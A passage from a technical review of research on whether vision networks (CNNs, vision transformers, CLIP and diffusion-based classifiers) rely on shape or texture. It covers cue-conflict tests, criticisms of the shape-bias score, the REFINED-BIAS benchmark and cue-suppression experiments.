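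The choice of measurement can't explain everything, because the ResNet-18 that Eulig and colleagues trained on textured digits also classified by shape. The images must account for much of the difference. Every triangle in Trifeature has the same outline apart from its position and tilt, and the label always matches the shape. In photographs, an animal's outline changes with its pose, and random crops often remove part of it, while its fur usually stays visible. Texture may also be easier to extract from photographs. It was the hardest of the three cues to decode from untrained networks in Trifeature, but *Shape or Texture* found it prominent from the start in a network learning ImageNet.

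The cropping and augmentation experiments directly support part of this account. They changed how reliable the cues were while keeping the photographs and labels the same, and the networks' preference changed too. The rest of the account is plausible but less certain, because no one has measured how well shape and texture each predict ImageNet's labels.

Another common suggestion is that ImageNet's narrow classes make networks more likely to use texture. The dataset includes many dog breeds with similar shapes, and a network may need to use the texture of their coats to tell them apart. Hermann and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect.

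Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, found that texture helps networks identify dog breeds. They trained networks on unlabeled photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. For each photograph, they made a scrambled version from randomly chosen patches, which kept a dog's fur and colors but not its shape. Training pushed the activations for the two versions apart, so the network had to rely on features that scrambling destroys. The more weight the researchers gave to this goal, the higher the shape bias became. At one setting, accuracy at identifying dog breeds fell from 72.9% to 67.6%, while accuracy at recognizing dogs barely changed, from 97.8% to 97.7%.

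Learning texture is therefore useful for a network trained to name breeds. This doesn't show that breeds are why ImageNet networks prefer texture for cats, bottles and airplanes. Texture is also useful for some other classes. Ge and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 could recognize dishrags, for example, reasonably well from texture alone.

Ecoset provides some evidence that narrow classes don't play a large role. Its categories are broad, yet a ResNet-50 that Lu and colleagues trained on it in the ordinary way had a shape bias of only 34%. That is higher than the usual figure of about 20% for ImageNet, but their ordinary training included blur and some gray pictures and avoided small crops. Hermann and colleagues got 36.1% on ImageNet with color distortion, blur and noise, so Ecoset's broader categories may have contributed little. Networks trained without class labels usually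 prefer texture too.

A direct test would be to train the same network twice on the same photographs, once with dogs labeled by breed and once with every breed labeled "dog", and compare the shape bias of the two resulting networks. None of these studies did this.

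## How much do architecture, training objective and scale set the preference?

Changes to the training pictures raised the shape bias of one architecture by more than 50 points. To measure how much the network itself contributes, researchers have to keep the pictures the same and change the architecture, the size or the objective (the task that training rewards). Few comparisons isolate one of these factors, because new architectures usually come with new training recipes and larger networks usually get more pictures.

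### CNNs trained on the same photographs

If ImageNet's labels cause the texture preference, training on the same photographs without labels should weaken it. Hermann and colleagues tested this with AlexNet and ResNet-50, using objectives that need no labels. In one, the network had to tell whether a picture was upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Exemplar rewarded similar activations for altered copies of the same photograph. SimCLR does much the same with copies altered by random crops, color distortion and blur. BigBiGAN trains an image generator together with a network that converts pictures into the generator's input codes.

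None of these objectives trains a network to classify objects, so the researchers froze the convolutional layers and trained new final layers on ImageNet's labels. They did the same with supervised networks, which had already been trained on labels. All figures are percentages.

| | AlexNet shape bias | ResNet-50 shape bias | ResNet-50 shape match | ResNet-50 texture match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
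| Supervised | 29.8 | 21.9 | 13.5 | 48.2 |
| Rotation | 47.0 | 32.3 | 14.2 | 29.8 |
| Exemplar | 29.9 | 14.4 | 7.5 | 44.7 |
| BigBiGAN | – | 31.9 | 17.7 | 37.7 |
| SimCLR | – | 37.0 | 17.3 | 29.4 |
| Supervised, with SimCLR's augmentation | – | 40.4 | 23.1 | 34.0 |

Every network still preferred texture. The rotation task raised the shape bias of both architectures, perhaps because a texture that looks the same at every angle doesn't help identify the rotation. But ResNet-50's shape bias rose because it gave far fewer texture answers, while its number of shape answers hardly increased.

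A supervised ResNet-50 trained for as long as SimCLR and with the same augmentation reached 40.4% (last row), compared with SimCLR's 37.0%. The augmentation and longer training, rather than the absence of labels, therefore explain the whole increase, and SimCLR's objective may even have lowered the shape bias slightly.

AlexNet scored 8 to 16 points higher than ResNet-50 on the three objectives they shared, but two versions of AlexNet written in different software differed by slightly more.

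Replacing convolution with attention made little difference to shape bias. Hermann and colleagues trained a version of ResNet-50 in which each position takes a weighted mix of activations from a 7 by 7 neighborhood. Its shape bias was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with the same settings. Convolution itself therefore does not make these networks prefer texture. The short range of each layer still could, because the attention version also combined only nearby positions.

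The researchers also tested CORnet, a family of networks modeled on the part of the primate brain that recognizes objects. CORnet-S, which best matches measurements of brains and behavior, had a shape bias of 20.3%. The simplest version, CORnet-Z, scored 14.9%. CORnet-R, which has recurrent connections, scored 36.7%. Recurrence may not be the reason, because the researchers did not train the networks themselves.

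Among 16 other ImageNet networks trained with identical settings, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias (correlation 0.66). AlexNet doesn't fit this pattern, since it is much less accurate than ResNet-50 but has a higher shape bias.

### Vision transformers

Distant patches can interact in a ViT's first layer, which might lead it to use global shape more than a CNN does. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a ViT of nearly the same size. After training on ImageNet, DeiT-S had the higher shape bias. However, ViTs such as DeiT usually train with heavy augmentation, which can raise shape bias in any architecture, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

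The same researchers then trained DeiT on Stylized-ImageNet without augmentation. DeiT-S reached a shape bias of 93% and the smaller DeiT-T reached 87%, compared with the 81% that Geirhos and colleagues got from a ResNet-50. Random crops, which Geirhos and colleagues generally used, might explain this gap, but heavy augmentation can't.

Naseer and colleagues also gave a single network two outputs. A DeiT normally bases its answer on the class token, an extra set of activations processed along with the image patches. They added a second one, the shape token, and trained it to imitate the ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet. In DeiT-S, the class token had a shape bias of 39% and the shape token 47%. They describe this as high shape bias and high texture bias in the same model, but both outputs still chose texture more often than shape.

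*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) compared four ViTs with a ResNet, all trained on the same two ImageNet collections. The ViTs had the higher shape bias, but the networks' sizes and training settings were not matched. When the researchers trained one ViT and the ResNet further on images altered by blur, noise, color distortion and other augmentations, the shape bias of both increased.

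*How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) provides the closest comparison. It trained a small ViT and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with various augmentations, then tested both on cue-conflict images. Random style transfer gave both architectures their highest shape bias, and penalizing the network for classifying altered copies of a picture differently also tended to raise it. The ResNet-50s still had a much lower shape bias than the ViTs, so ViTs seem to keep some advantage when the data and augmentation are similar. Self-attention may not be the whole reason, since Kim and colleagues, who use a different test of shape, emphasize mechanisms that build from local to global information.

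### Scale, captions and prompts

Some of the highest scores for shape preference belong to very large networks. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) compared several of them on 17 tests from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). One test uses cue-conflict images, and the others use sketches, silhouettes, blurred pictures and similar images. The comparison included 52 earlier networks, most of which preferred texture. Those networks differed in several ways at once, so their scores can't separate the effect of architecture from the effects of data and augmentation.

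The table shows some of the results as percentages. Accuracy is the average over all 17 tests.

| | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 21 | 56 |
| ViT-L, trained on ImageNet-21K | 42 | 73 |
| ViT-22B, trained on 4 billion pictures | 87 | 80 |
| CLIP with 80 prompts | 57 | 71 |
| CLIP with one prompt | 80 | 55 |

ViT-22B has 22 billion weights, far more than ViT-L, but it was also trained on far more images, so either difference could explain its 87%. Larger networks don't always score that high. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports 60% for OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, which is larger than the CLIP network in the table but scored only three points higher with the same number of prompts.

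CLIP learns from captioned pictures, using one network for the pictures and another for the text. Training rewards similar activations for a picture and its own caption. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". Researchers often average the results over 80 wordings of these texts.

CLIP's shape bias was 23 points higher and its accuracy 16 points lower when researchers used one prompt wording instead of 80. The wording affects only the text network, so the image network's activations for each picture were identical in both tests. A network's preference can therefore depend on both what it extracts from a picture and how researchers turn its activations into an answer.

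*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) is about deliberately steering the preference between shape and texture in vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. In prompt steering, rewording the request shifts this preference without further training.

Lu and colleagues tested several models on IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene form a larger shape. Three general-purpose models usually failed to name the shape, even when explicitly asked to look for it. Gemini 2.0 Flash named it in 21.2% of the pictures, ChatGPT-4o in 15.2% and Llama 4 Scout in 12.5%. A ResNet-50 trained on the researchers' infant-like schedule reached 36.2%. Newer models have since replaced the three general-purpose ones and may do better.

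IllusionBench also tested two versions of CLIP, one with a ResNet-50 and one with a ViT. They identified the shape in 16.7% and 15.5% of the pictures, respectively, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. CLIP's training, which differs from the ordinary ResNet-50's in both data and objective, therefore mattered more than the choice between a CNN and a ViT.

In 2025, Lu and colleagues' network scored 90% for reliance on shape on the cue-conflict images, higher than all the vision-language models they tested. They call this the strongest reliance on shape reported so far, but Jaini and colleagues had already measured higher scores for image generators.

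*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision networks relied mainly on texture, while classifiers trained with language guidance shifted markedly toward shape. The test used conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, so the results aren't directly comparable with the other scores.

### Image generators as classifiers

Jaini and colleagues used three text-to-image generators as classifiers. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture $x$, the researchers added noise to it and had the model reconstruct it from the prompt "A bad photo of a" followed by a class name. They repeated this for every class and chose the one whose reconstructions were closest to the original:

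$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[w_t \left\lVert x - \tilde{x}(x_t, y, t)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture at noise level $t$, $\tilde{x}$ is the reconstruction for class $y$, and $w_t$ is a weight that is larger at low noise levels. Stable Diffusion makes the comparison on a compressed version of the picture. The third generator, Parti, builds pictures piece by piece and directly gives a probability for the picture given each prompt.

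Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%, close to the human average of 96%. These three generators differ from ordinary classifiers in training data, size and use of language as well as in objective. Their lead over CLIP also depends on the number of prompts. The generators used one prompt, and CLIP reached 80% with one prompt, so the fairer comparison leaves a gap of 12 to 19 points rather than 35 to 42.

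Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise in diffusion training makes a model ignore fine texture. To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with similar noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when the test images were noisy too. They compare the 78% with the 62% that Hermann and colleagues achieved with augmentation, but Hermann and colleagues did not add noise to the test images, so the comparable figure is 57%.

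Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation for Imagen's score. Imagen's base model takes pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels, so the test images had to be shrunk, which removes much of their fine texture. When Wolff and colleagues shrank the images to that size and enlarged them again, the shape bias of OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 rose from 60% to 91%. Blurring them raised it to 96%, and a standard ResNet-101 reached 80% on blurred images. Neither network had extra training.

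This shows that a network can score near the human level without a generative objective. It also shows how much the score depends on the test pictures, because the blur removed their texture without changing the network. But low resolution can't fully explain the other two generators' scores, because Jaini and colleagues gave Parti pictures of 256 by 256 pixels and Stable Diffusion 512 by 512, both larger than the 224 by 224 that standard classifiers use.

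Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the objective while keeping the architecture, size and data fixed. They used the fact that a classifier's raw scores can also say how probable a picture is. If $f_y(x)$ is the score for class $y$, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}, \qquad p(x) \propto \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

With two classes, scores of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 5 and 3. But $p(x)$, the probability the model assigns to the picture itself, is about 20 times as high with scores of 5 and 3. Ordinary training uses only the class probabilities. Generative training also raises $p(x)$ for real pictures and lowers it for pictures the model generates.

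A setting $\alpha$ controlled the mix of discriminative and generative training, from 0 for purely discriminative (which only teaches the network to name the class) to 1 for purely generative. Shape bias rose steadily with $\alpha$ and reached about 70% in the best mixed networks. Shape bias at $\alpha = 1$ meant little because that network never learned to classify. The researchers suggest that a classifier can succeed with local texture, whereas a generative model has to account for how the whole picture fits together.

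They also changed the test images step by step to make them more probable under each network. This weakened fine texture, preserved the overall shape and raised the shape bias further, but only in networks with a substantial generative component. Generative training may therefore work partly like a learned blur. Unlike in the experiment by Wolff and colleagues, the difference came from training, since the networks were otherwise the same.

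### Separating objects from their background

A network can use shape for one task and texture for another. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether 25 ViTs use shape to separate an object (the figure) from its surroundings (the ground). The researchers ran photographs with one main object through each frozen network and trained linear probes to classify every patch as figure or ground. They then filled the object and background with random textures or colors while keeping the outlines, and applied the same probes without retraining.

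Another test used invented shapes surrounded by a background. The table shows the accuracy in percent for some of the networks and for two simple rules.

| | Photographs | Random textures | Surrounded shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-3-L | 98.1 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| DINOv3-L | 97.4 | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| CLIP-L | 97.0 | 96.6 | 96.1 |
| SigLIP-2-L | 97.4 | 95.7 | 91.9 |
| DeiT-3-L | 98.2 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| FlexiViT-B | 95.8 | 85.8 | 78.7 |
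| Rule based on a patch's position | 79.8 | 79.8 | 72.1 |
| Rule based on a region's area | 92.4 | 94.4 | 66.0 |

Most of the probes lost little accuracy when the textures changed. That alone is not conclusive, because a rule given the true regions and using only their area scored 94.4%, better than the probes for nine of the networks. The surrounded shapes are stronger evidence because the researchers chose their sizes and positions to defeat such rules, and all 25 networks did better than both rules tested. The probes also tended to classify convex regions as the object, with up to 73.0% accuracy, but showed no clear preference for symmetrical ones.

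Probes did much worse on untrained networks, so this ability came from training. Larger versions usually did better than smaller ones. The networks trained to name objects lost the most accuracy when the textures changed, although DeiT-3 did better than the others in that group. The networks also differed in their training images, so the training objective may not be the cause of the larger loss.

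The researchers argue that their results challenge the common view that neural networks rely mainly on texture. The evidence is weaker for naming objects. CLIP-L lost only 0.4 points when the textures changed, yet it had a shape bias of only 57% with 80 prompts. It could use a cat's outline to find the animal and still depend heavily on its fur to name it. The researchers acknowledge that their probes don't show how a network uses this information in later tasks.

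### What remains when data and augmentation match

Among CNNs trained on the same photographs, the network's design and the choice between SimCLR and labels account for little of the variation in shape bias. Local attention changed the score by 3 points and SimCLR's objective changed it by 3.4, while AlexNet and ResNet-50 differed by at most 16. Augmentation and the infant-like schedule had far larger effects on ResNet-50. Lu and colleagues found that their schedule also raised shape bias in networks trained without labels.

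ViTs probably keep some advantage over CNNs when both train on similar pictures, but the two versions of CLIP show that it doesn't appear on every test of shape. In the one experiment that kept the data and architecture the same, a generative objective had a large effect. The effect of scale is the least certain, because the network with the largest increase had both more weights and more training pictures.

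## Do cue-conflict images and the shape-bias score measure what they are meant to?

Blurring the test pictures or using fewer text prompts raised the shape bias of some networks by more than 20 points, even though the networks that processed the pictures stayed the same. Shape bias may therefore depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Critics have criticized the pictures, the screen on which people gave their answers, and the score itself. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, so it matters which of these criticisms are valid.

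### Color and shape in the textures

Burgert and colleagues point out that a stylized texture also contains other cues. In one of their examples, a boat with the texture of chairs also has the chairs' color and pieces of their outlines. A network that answers "chair" may therefore have recognized part of a chair.

Burgert and colleagues argue from example pictures, but Kim and colleagues measured the problem. For each category, they compared how accurately ImageNet networks recognized the shape in the conflict pictures with how accurately they recognized silhouettes and edge drawings. Categories that were easy in the conflict pictures also tended to be easy as edge drawings, but not as silhouettes. The conflict pictures therefore seem to preserve local contours better than global shape. Accuracy on the textures also correlated with accuracy on the pure shapes, which suggests that the textures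 contained some shape information.

Geirhos and colleagues define texture broadly enough to include repeated objects, which partly answers this objection. By that definition, recognizing a repeated chair leg still counts as a texture answer, and the experiment compares local patterns with the form of a whole object. However, the definition doesn't address color, and it means that a low shape bias doesn't necessarily show a preference for texture in the everyday sense, such as fur or brickwork.

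Shape answers are ambiguous too, because a network can base them on local contours. Wen and colleagues tested sensitivity to global shape with sets of three pictures: a photograph and two scrambled versions that kept its texture but not its overall structure. They took the network's odd one out to be the picture whose activations differed most from those of the other two. People picked the photograph in 85.5% of trials, an ordinary ResNet-50 in 69.4%, and a ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures in 52.6%. Stylized training greatly raises shape bias, so a network can have a high shape bias without being more sensitive to global shape.

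Some of the cues are hard to recognize. In one picture, elephant skin completely hides a keyboard. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in conflict pictures, and the participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. In the original study, observers recognized 90% of the texture photographs before stylization. The two studies used different people and procedures, but stylization probably made the textures much harder to identify.

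The choice of the 16 categories adds to the problem. They come from an earlier study of how well people and networks cope with degraded pictures, for which objects with clear outlines were a sensible choice. Some of them, such as boats and cars, have mostly plain surfaces. People's shape bias of 95.9% may therefore be partly due to textures they could not identify, rather than to a preference for shape over an equally clear texture.

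### Texture in the background

Style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object. Burgert and colleagues give the example of an airplane surrounded by a clock texture. A CNN combines evidence from all parts of a picture, so it could predict the texture's class just because the texture covers more of the picture. If an object covers 30% of the picture and a network averages its scores over small patches, as a BagNet does, 70% of the patches support only the texture's class.

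Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, had already tested the effect of the background. They faded the background of each original conflict picture to white, producing six versions. They also replaced the classification task with a procedure from research on children. In each trial, a network processed a conflict picture, a picture with the same shape and a picture with the same texture. The trial counted as a shape choice if the activations for the conflict picture were closer to those for the same-shape picture, and as a texture choice otherwise, so the researchers didn't have to discard any trials.

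With the original backgrounds, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose shape in 2% of trials. With white backgrounds, it chose shape slightly more often than texture. Two ViTs, one from CLIP, and a CNN trained on video from a child's head-mounted camera reached 70% to 80%. Every network's shape bias rose steadily as the background faded.

A ResNet-50 with random weights also preferred shape, even with the original backgrounds, although it couldn't recognize any objects. The procedure therefore measures, at least partly, something other than how a network identifies objects. The network may have preferred shape because the two pictures with the same shape covered exactly the same pixels. When Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions on white backgrounds, the scores varied more, but all the networks still preferred shape. More importantly, fading the background had a very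 similar effect on the supervised networks when they used the original classification procedure.

Doshi and colleagues then compared the original pictures with the white-background versions on 86 networks, using a shape bias adjusted for accuracy. Removing the background texture consistently and substantially raised the score. For ordinary networks, it raised the score about as much as stylized training did on the original pictures.

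The white-background pictures aren't neutral either. They contain less texture, but they also show the object's outline much more clearly. Keeping the texture off the background makes them more realistic, but the plain white makes them less so, since few photographs have such a background. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves used white backgrounds in a test with silhouettes filled with flat patches of texture. The 32 people in that test still preferred shape, while the networks preferred texture less strongly than they did on the stylized pictures. People and CNNs therefore differ even without texture in the background, although the size of the gap depends on it.

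### The response screen

The icons that people clicked on in the original experiment showed the outlines of typical objects. Burgert and colleagues suspect that this encouraged people to match the picture's outline to an icon's, especially when they weren't sure which cue to use.

The control experiments by Geirhos and colleagues partly answer this objection. People told to go by texture still had a substantial shape bias. They also took longer to answer, with a median of 942 milliseconds compared with 828 for people given neutral instructions. But every group used the same icons, and the icons may have made it harder to go by texture.

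The outline icons on the response screen may have increased people's shape bias, but they probably don't account for most of it. People used the same screen to classify texture photographs without a cue conflict and got 90% right, so they could match elephant skin with the outline of an elephant when no other shape was competing. Burgert and colleagues used a screen with written category names and a "not clear" button, but they did not test conflict pictures. Repeating the original experiment with their screen would show how much the icons matter.

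### What the ratio leaves out

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network recognizes either cue. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures correctly has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that names 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. Doshi and colleagues note that the score can rise because a network gets better at using shape or because it gets worse at using texture.

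Real networks can have the same shape bias even when one identifies both the shape and the texture less often than the other. Hermann and colleagues trained one AlexNet with labels and another with the Exemplar objective, and both had a shape bias of about 30%. The network trained with labels chose the shape's class for 17.5% of the cue-conflict images and the texture's class for 41.2%, while the Exemplar network chose the shape's class for 12.6% and the texture's class for 29.5%.

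A higher shape-bias score can reflect more shape answers or fewer texture answers, and readers can't tell which from the ratio alone. This is a problem with how researchers report the results more than with the experiment. Geirhos and colleagues showed each network's shape bias next to the share of pictures on which it recognized either cue, and Hermann and colleagues reported shape match and texture match. Readers can use those figures to tell the two cases apart.

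Kim and colleagues also object to limiting the answer to 16 categories. Suppose a network's three most likely labels for a picture are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order. Because "rabbit" is not one of the 16 categories, the test records "cat". If the picture has the shape of a cat, the test counts this as a shape answer.

Restricting the network's choices to 16 categories makes little difference for an ordinary ResNet-50. Kim and colleagues measured a shape bias of 19% with all 1,000 ImageNet labels and 22% with the 16 categories. The effect was much larger for a ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures with small changes designed to cause errors. Its shape bias was 90% with all the labels and 74% with the 16 categories. The restriction makes the networks' task more like the one given to people, who also had to choose from 16 categories.

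### A test with one cue per picture

In March 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. Each of its pictures contains one cue instead of two conflicting ones. Its 20 classes each cover one or more ImageNet classes. The researchers chose ten for their distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten for their distinctive textures, such as cheetahs, strawberries and brain coral. They collected 300 photographs per class, or 6,000 in total.

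To make a shape picture, the researchers separated the object from its background, blurred its surface and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, they cut patches of several sizes from inside the object and rearranged them, which removed the outline and broke up larger structures. They then inspected the pictures by hand and discarded poor ones, but their main comparisons led to the same conclusions without this step.

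The score uses the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all the labels:

$$\text{Shape-Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{shape},i}}, \qquad \text{Texture-Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{texture},i}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pictures and $r$ is the rank of the correct class for picture $i$. If a network ranks the correct class first for one shape picture, second for another and tenth for a third, its shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. Its ordinary accuracy would be 33%, because accuracy gives no credit for second place. Kim and colleagues then define preference as

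$$\text{shape preference} = \frac{\text{Shape-Sens}}{\text{Shape-Sens} + \text{Texture-Sens}},$$

with texture preference making up the rest. This is still a ratio, so it has the same weakness as shape bias. The improvement comes from reporting the two sensitivities alongside it.

People found the new pictures much easier than the conflict pictures. A group of 66 people correctly named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures in the new pictures. Agreement between people, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.80 for textures and 0.98 for shapes on the new pictures, compared with 0.29 and 0.73 on the conflict pictures. The comparison somewhat favors the new pictures, because people had to name only one cue in each of them but both cues in each conflict picture.

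White contours on a black background look nothing like photographs, which is why Geirhos and colleagues turned to stylization. Kim and colleagues reply that CNNs trained on ImageNet recognize the new pictures fairly well, naming 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures on average. When the same networks could choose from all of ImageNet's labels, they gave the shape's class for only 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture's class for 21%.

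The table compares the two tests, using figures from Kim and colleagues. Shape bias and shape preference are percentages, and the sensitivities range from 0 to 1. The first six networks are versions of ResNet-50. Mixed augmentation includes blending pairs of training pictures.

| | Shape bias, conflict pictures | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50 |
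| Mixed augmentation | 20 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 56 |
| Stylized and ordinary pictures | 37 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 59 |
| The same, then ordinary pictures only | 23 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 56 |
| SimCLR | 25 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 58 |
| Strong adversarial training | 74 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 46 |
| AlexNet | 26 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 39 |
| VGG-16 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 45 |
| BagNet-33 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 23 |

Kim and colleagues report that the texture preference of an ordinary ResNet-50 falls from 0.77 on the cue-conflict images to 0.49 on their own images. The sensitivities in the table give 0.50 instead, but both figures are roughly an even split.

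The sensitivities show differences that shape bias does not. Mixed augmentation hardly changed ResNet-50's shape bias, but it greatly improved recognition of shapes and also helped with textures. Strong adversarial training more than tripled the shape bias but made the network worse at recognizing both cues. The new preference score can mislead in the same way as the old one. For example, the SimCLR network's shape preference is eight points higher than the ordinary ResNet-50's, mostly because the SimCLR network is worse at recognizing textures.

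BagNet-33 is a useful check on the pictures because it can't relate distant parts of an object. As expected, it does very well on the textures and badly on the shapes. CNNs that can combine information from a larger area tended to have higher shape sensitivity and lower texture sensitivity. The networks also differ in other ways, so the size of this area may not be the cause.

Kim and colleagues found a similar discrepancy when they reduced the precision of ResNets' weights and activations in stages from 32 bits to 2. Shape bias rose on the conflict pictures, which seems to suggest that the lower-precision networks used shape more. But on the new pictures, sensitivity to both shape and texture fell.

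### Does the new test still measure preference?

Kim and colleagues argue that a network's preference for one cue means little if it can't recognize the other, so a test should first measure how well the network recognizes each cue by itself.

But a network can use two cues equally well without giving them equal weight. The imaginary network that adds three points for texture and two for shape would classify every pure texture and every pure shape correctly, so its shape preference would be 50%, even though it always chooses texture when the two conflict.

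The human results show that this is a practical problem. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. If accuracy were used to measure sensitivity, their shape preference would be about 53%, close to the 50% of an ordinary ResNet-50. Yet when the cues conflict, people nearly always answer by shape and ResNet-50 usually answers by texture. The new test is a better measure of how well a network recognizes each cue, but it can't replace the old test for measuring which cue determines the answer in a conflict.

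Another difficulty is that the shape score comes from objects with distinctive shapes, and the texture score from different objects with distinctive textures. A network could do well on both, and the scores still wouldn't show whether it recognizes a cheetah in a photograph by its spots or its outline. The balance between the scores also depends on how hard the chosen classes are to recognize. Harder textures would have given ResNet-50 a shape preference above 50%.

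Kim and colleagues defend their selection of classes by comparing it with a set of less distinctive ones. With their chosen classes, the four kinds of training they expected to favor shape did significantly raise shape preference, while adversarial training had no significant effect. With the less distinctive classes, only adversarial training had a significant effect. They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive classes. The comparison may also mean that their results apply only to objects that can be identified from a single cue. Some of the groups contained only three networks, so the lack of a significant effect could also be due to chance.

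They also judged the tests partly by whether the results matched their expectations about each kind of training. White-background conflict pictures showed no significant change for any of the five kinds, which they count as a failure of the pictures. But if their expectations are wrong, an accurate test could fail this check. The drop in both sensitivities after strong adversarial training is more convincing because it doesn't depend on an expectation about preference.

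### Which earlier conclusions survive

It is not disputed that people usually give the shape's class on the stylized pictures of Geirhos and colleagues, while ordinary CNNs usually give the texture's. A difference in the same direction appears in REFINED-BIAS, where people recognized shapes better than textures and CNNs on average did the opposite. However, that average includes BagNets, and ResNet-50 recognized both equally well. The size of the gap between people and networks is much less certain, because it depends on the background, on how recognizable the textures are and possibly on the icons.

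Texture-biased networks still learn a good deal about shape, but they lose some of that information shortly before they give an answer. Hermann and colleagues trained probes on cue-conflict images and could decode shape from both AlexNet and ResNet-50. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the probes decoded shape more accurately than texture. Shape became harder to decode in the layers after those, and also after ResNet-50's final pooling step.

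The effects of training images are well supported because they also appear in measures other than the shape-bias ratio. For example, the combined augmentations of Hermann and colleagues raised ResNet-50's shape match as well as its shape bias. Using center crops instead of random crops also raised shape match in all four architectures they tested. In ResNet-50, it rose from 11.7% to 16.3%. In Inception-ResNet v2, texture match also rose slightly, so the higher shape bias can't have come from fewer texture answers.

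Besides making networks ignore texture, stylized training improved their ability to recognize shapes. Training on both stylized and ordinary pictures raised ResNet-50's shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.73. Further training on ordinary pictures undid the gain in shape bias but lowered shape sensitivity only to 0.68. The test by Wen and colleagues shows that the improved ability need not involve global shape.

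Comparisons between architectures are less reliable. AlexNet had the highest shape bias of the four networks in the original experiment, but in REFINED-BIAS it has lower shape sensitivity and shape preference than VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Its higher shape bias therefore doesn't show that it recognizes shapes better. Doshi and colleagues found a similar mismatch with images that arrange the same pieces into two different objects. Methods that greatly raised shape bias hardly improved recognition of these images.

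The broadest conclusion, that CNNs recognize objects in ordinary photographs mainly by texture, is the most doubtful. A conflict test can't establish it, because the cues in ordinary photographs usually agree. Burgert and colleagues found that disrupting local shape reduced CNNs' accuracy more than weakening texture did, but *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse after adjusting for how much each change damages the picture.

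## What do networks rely on when cues are removed instead of set in conflict?

A suppression test weakens one cue in an ordinary photograph and leaves the others in agreement, so it is more directly relevant to everyday recognition than a conflict test. Burgert and colleagues ran such a test on twelve networks and twenty people and concluded that ordinary CNNs depend mostly on local shape, not texture. The accuracy figures clearly support that conclusion, but some of the three cues were harder to remove than others.

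### How the cues are suppressed

Burgert and colleagues suppress shape by cutting a photograph into square tiles and shuffling them. A 3 by 3 grid leaves tiles about 75 pixels wide, large enough to show a dog's head, and they count this as removing global shape. A 6 by 6 grid leaves tiles about 37 pixels wide, and they count this as removing local shape. They suppress texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with its neighbors but gives more weight to neighbors of a similar color, so it smooths fur more than it blurs the edge between a dog and a lawn. They suppress color by converting the photograph to grayscale.

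The researchers checked the texture and shape transformations on 800 ImageNet photographs. They measured texture by the variation in brightness within small windows and by the amount of fine detail. They measured shape by comparing the edges and brightness gradients with those of the original photograph. The table shows the average of each pair of measures, as a percentage of its value for the unaltered photograph. It also includes two alternative transformations, a plain blur and rotating each tile in place.

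| | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 52 | 80 |
| Gaussian blur | 35 | 66 |
| Tiles shuffled, 6 by 6 | 100 | 18 |
| Tiles rotated, 6 by 6 | 100 | 29 |

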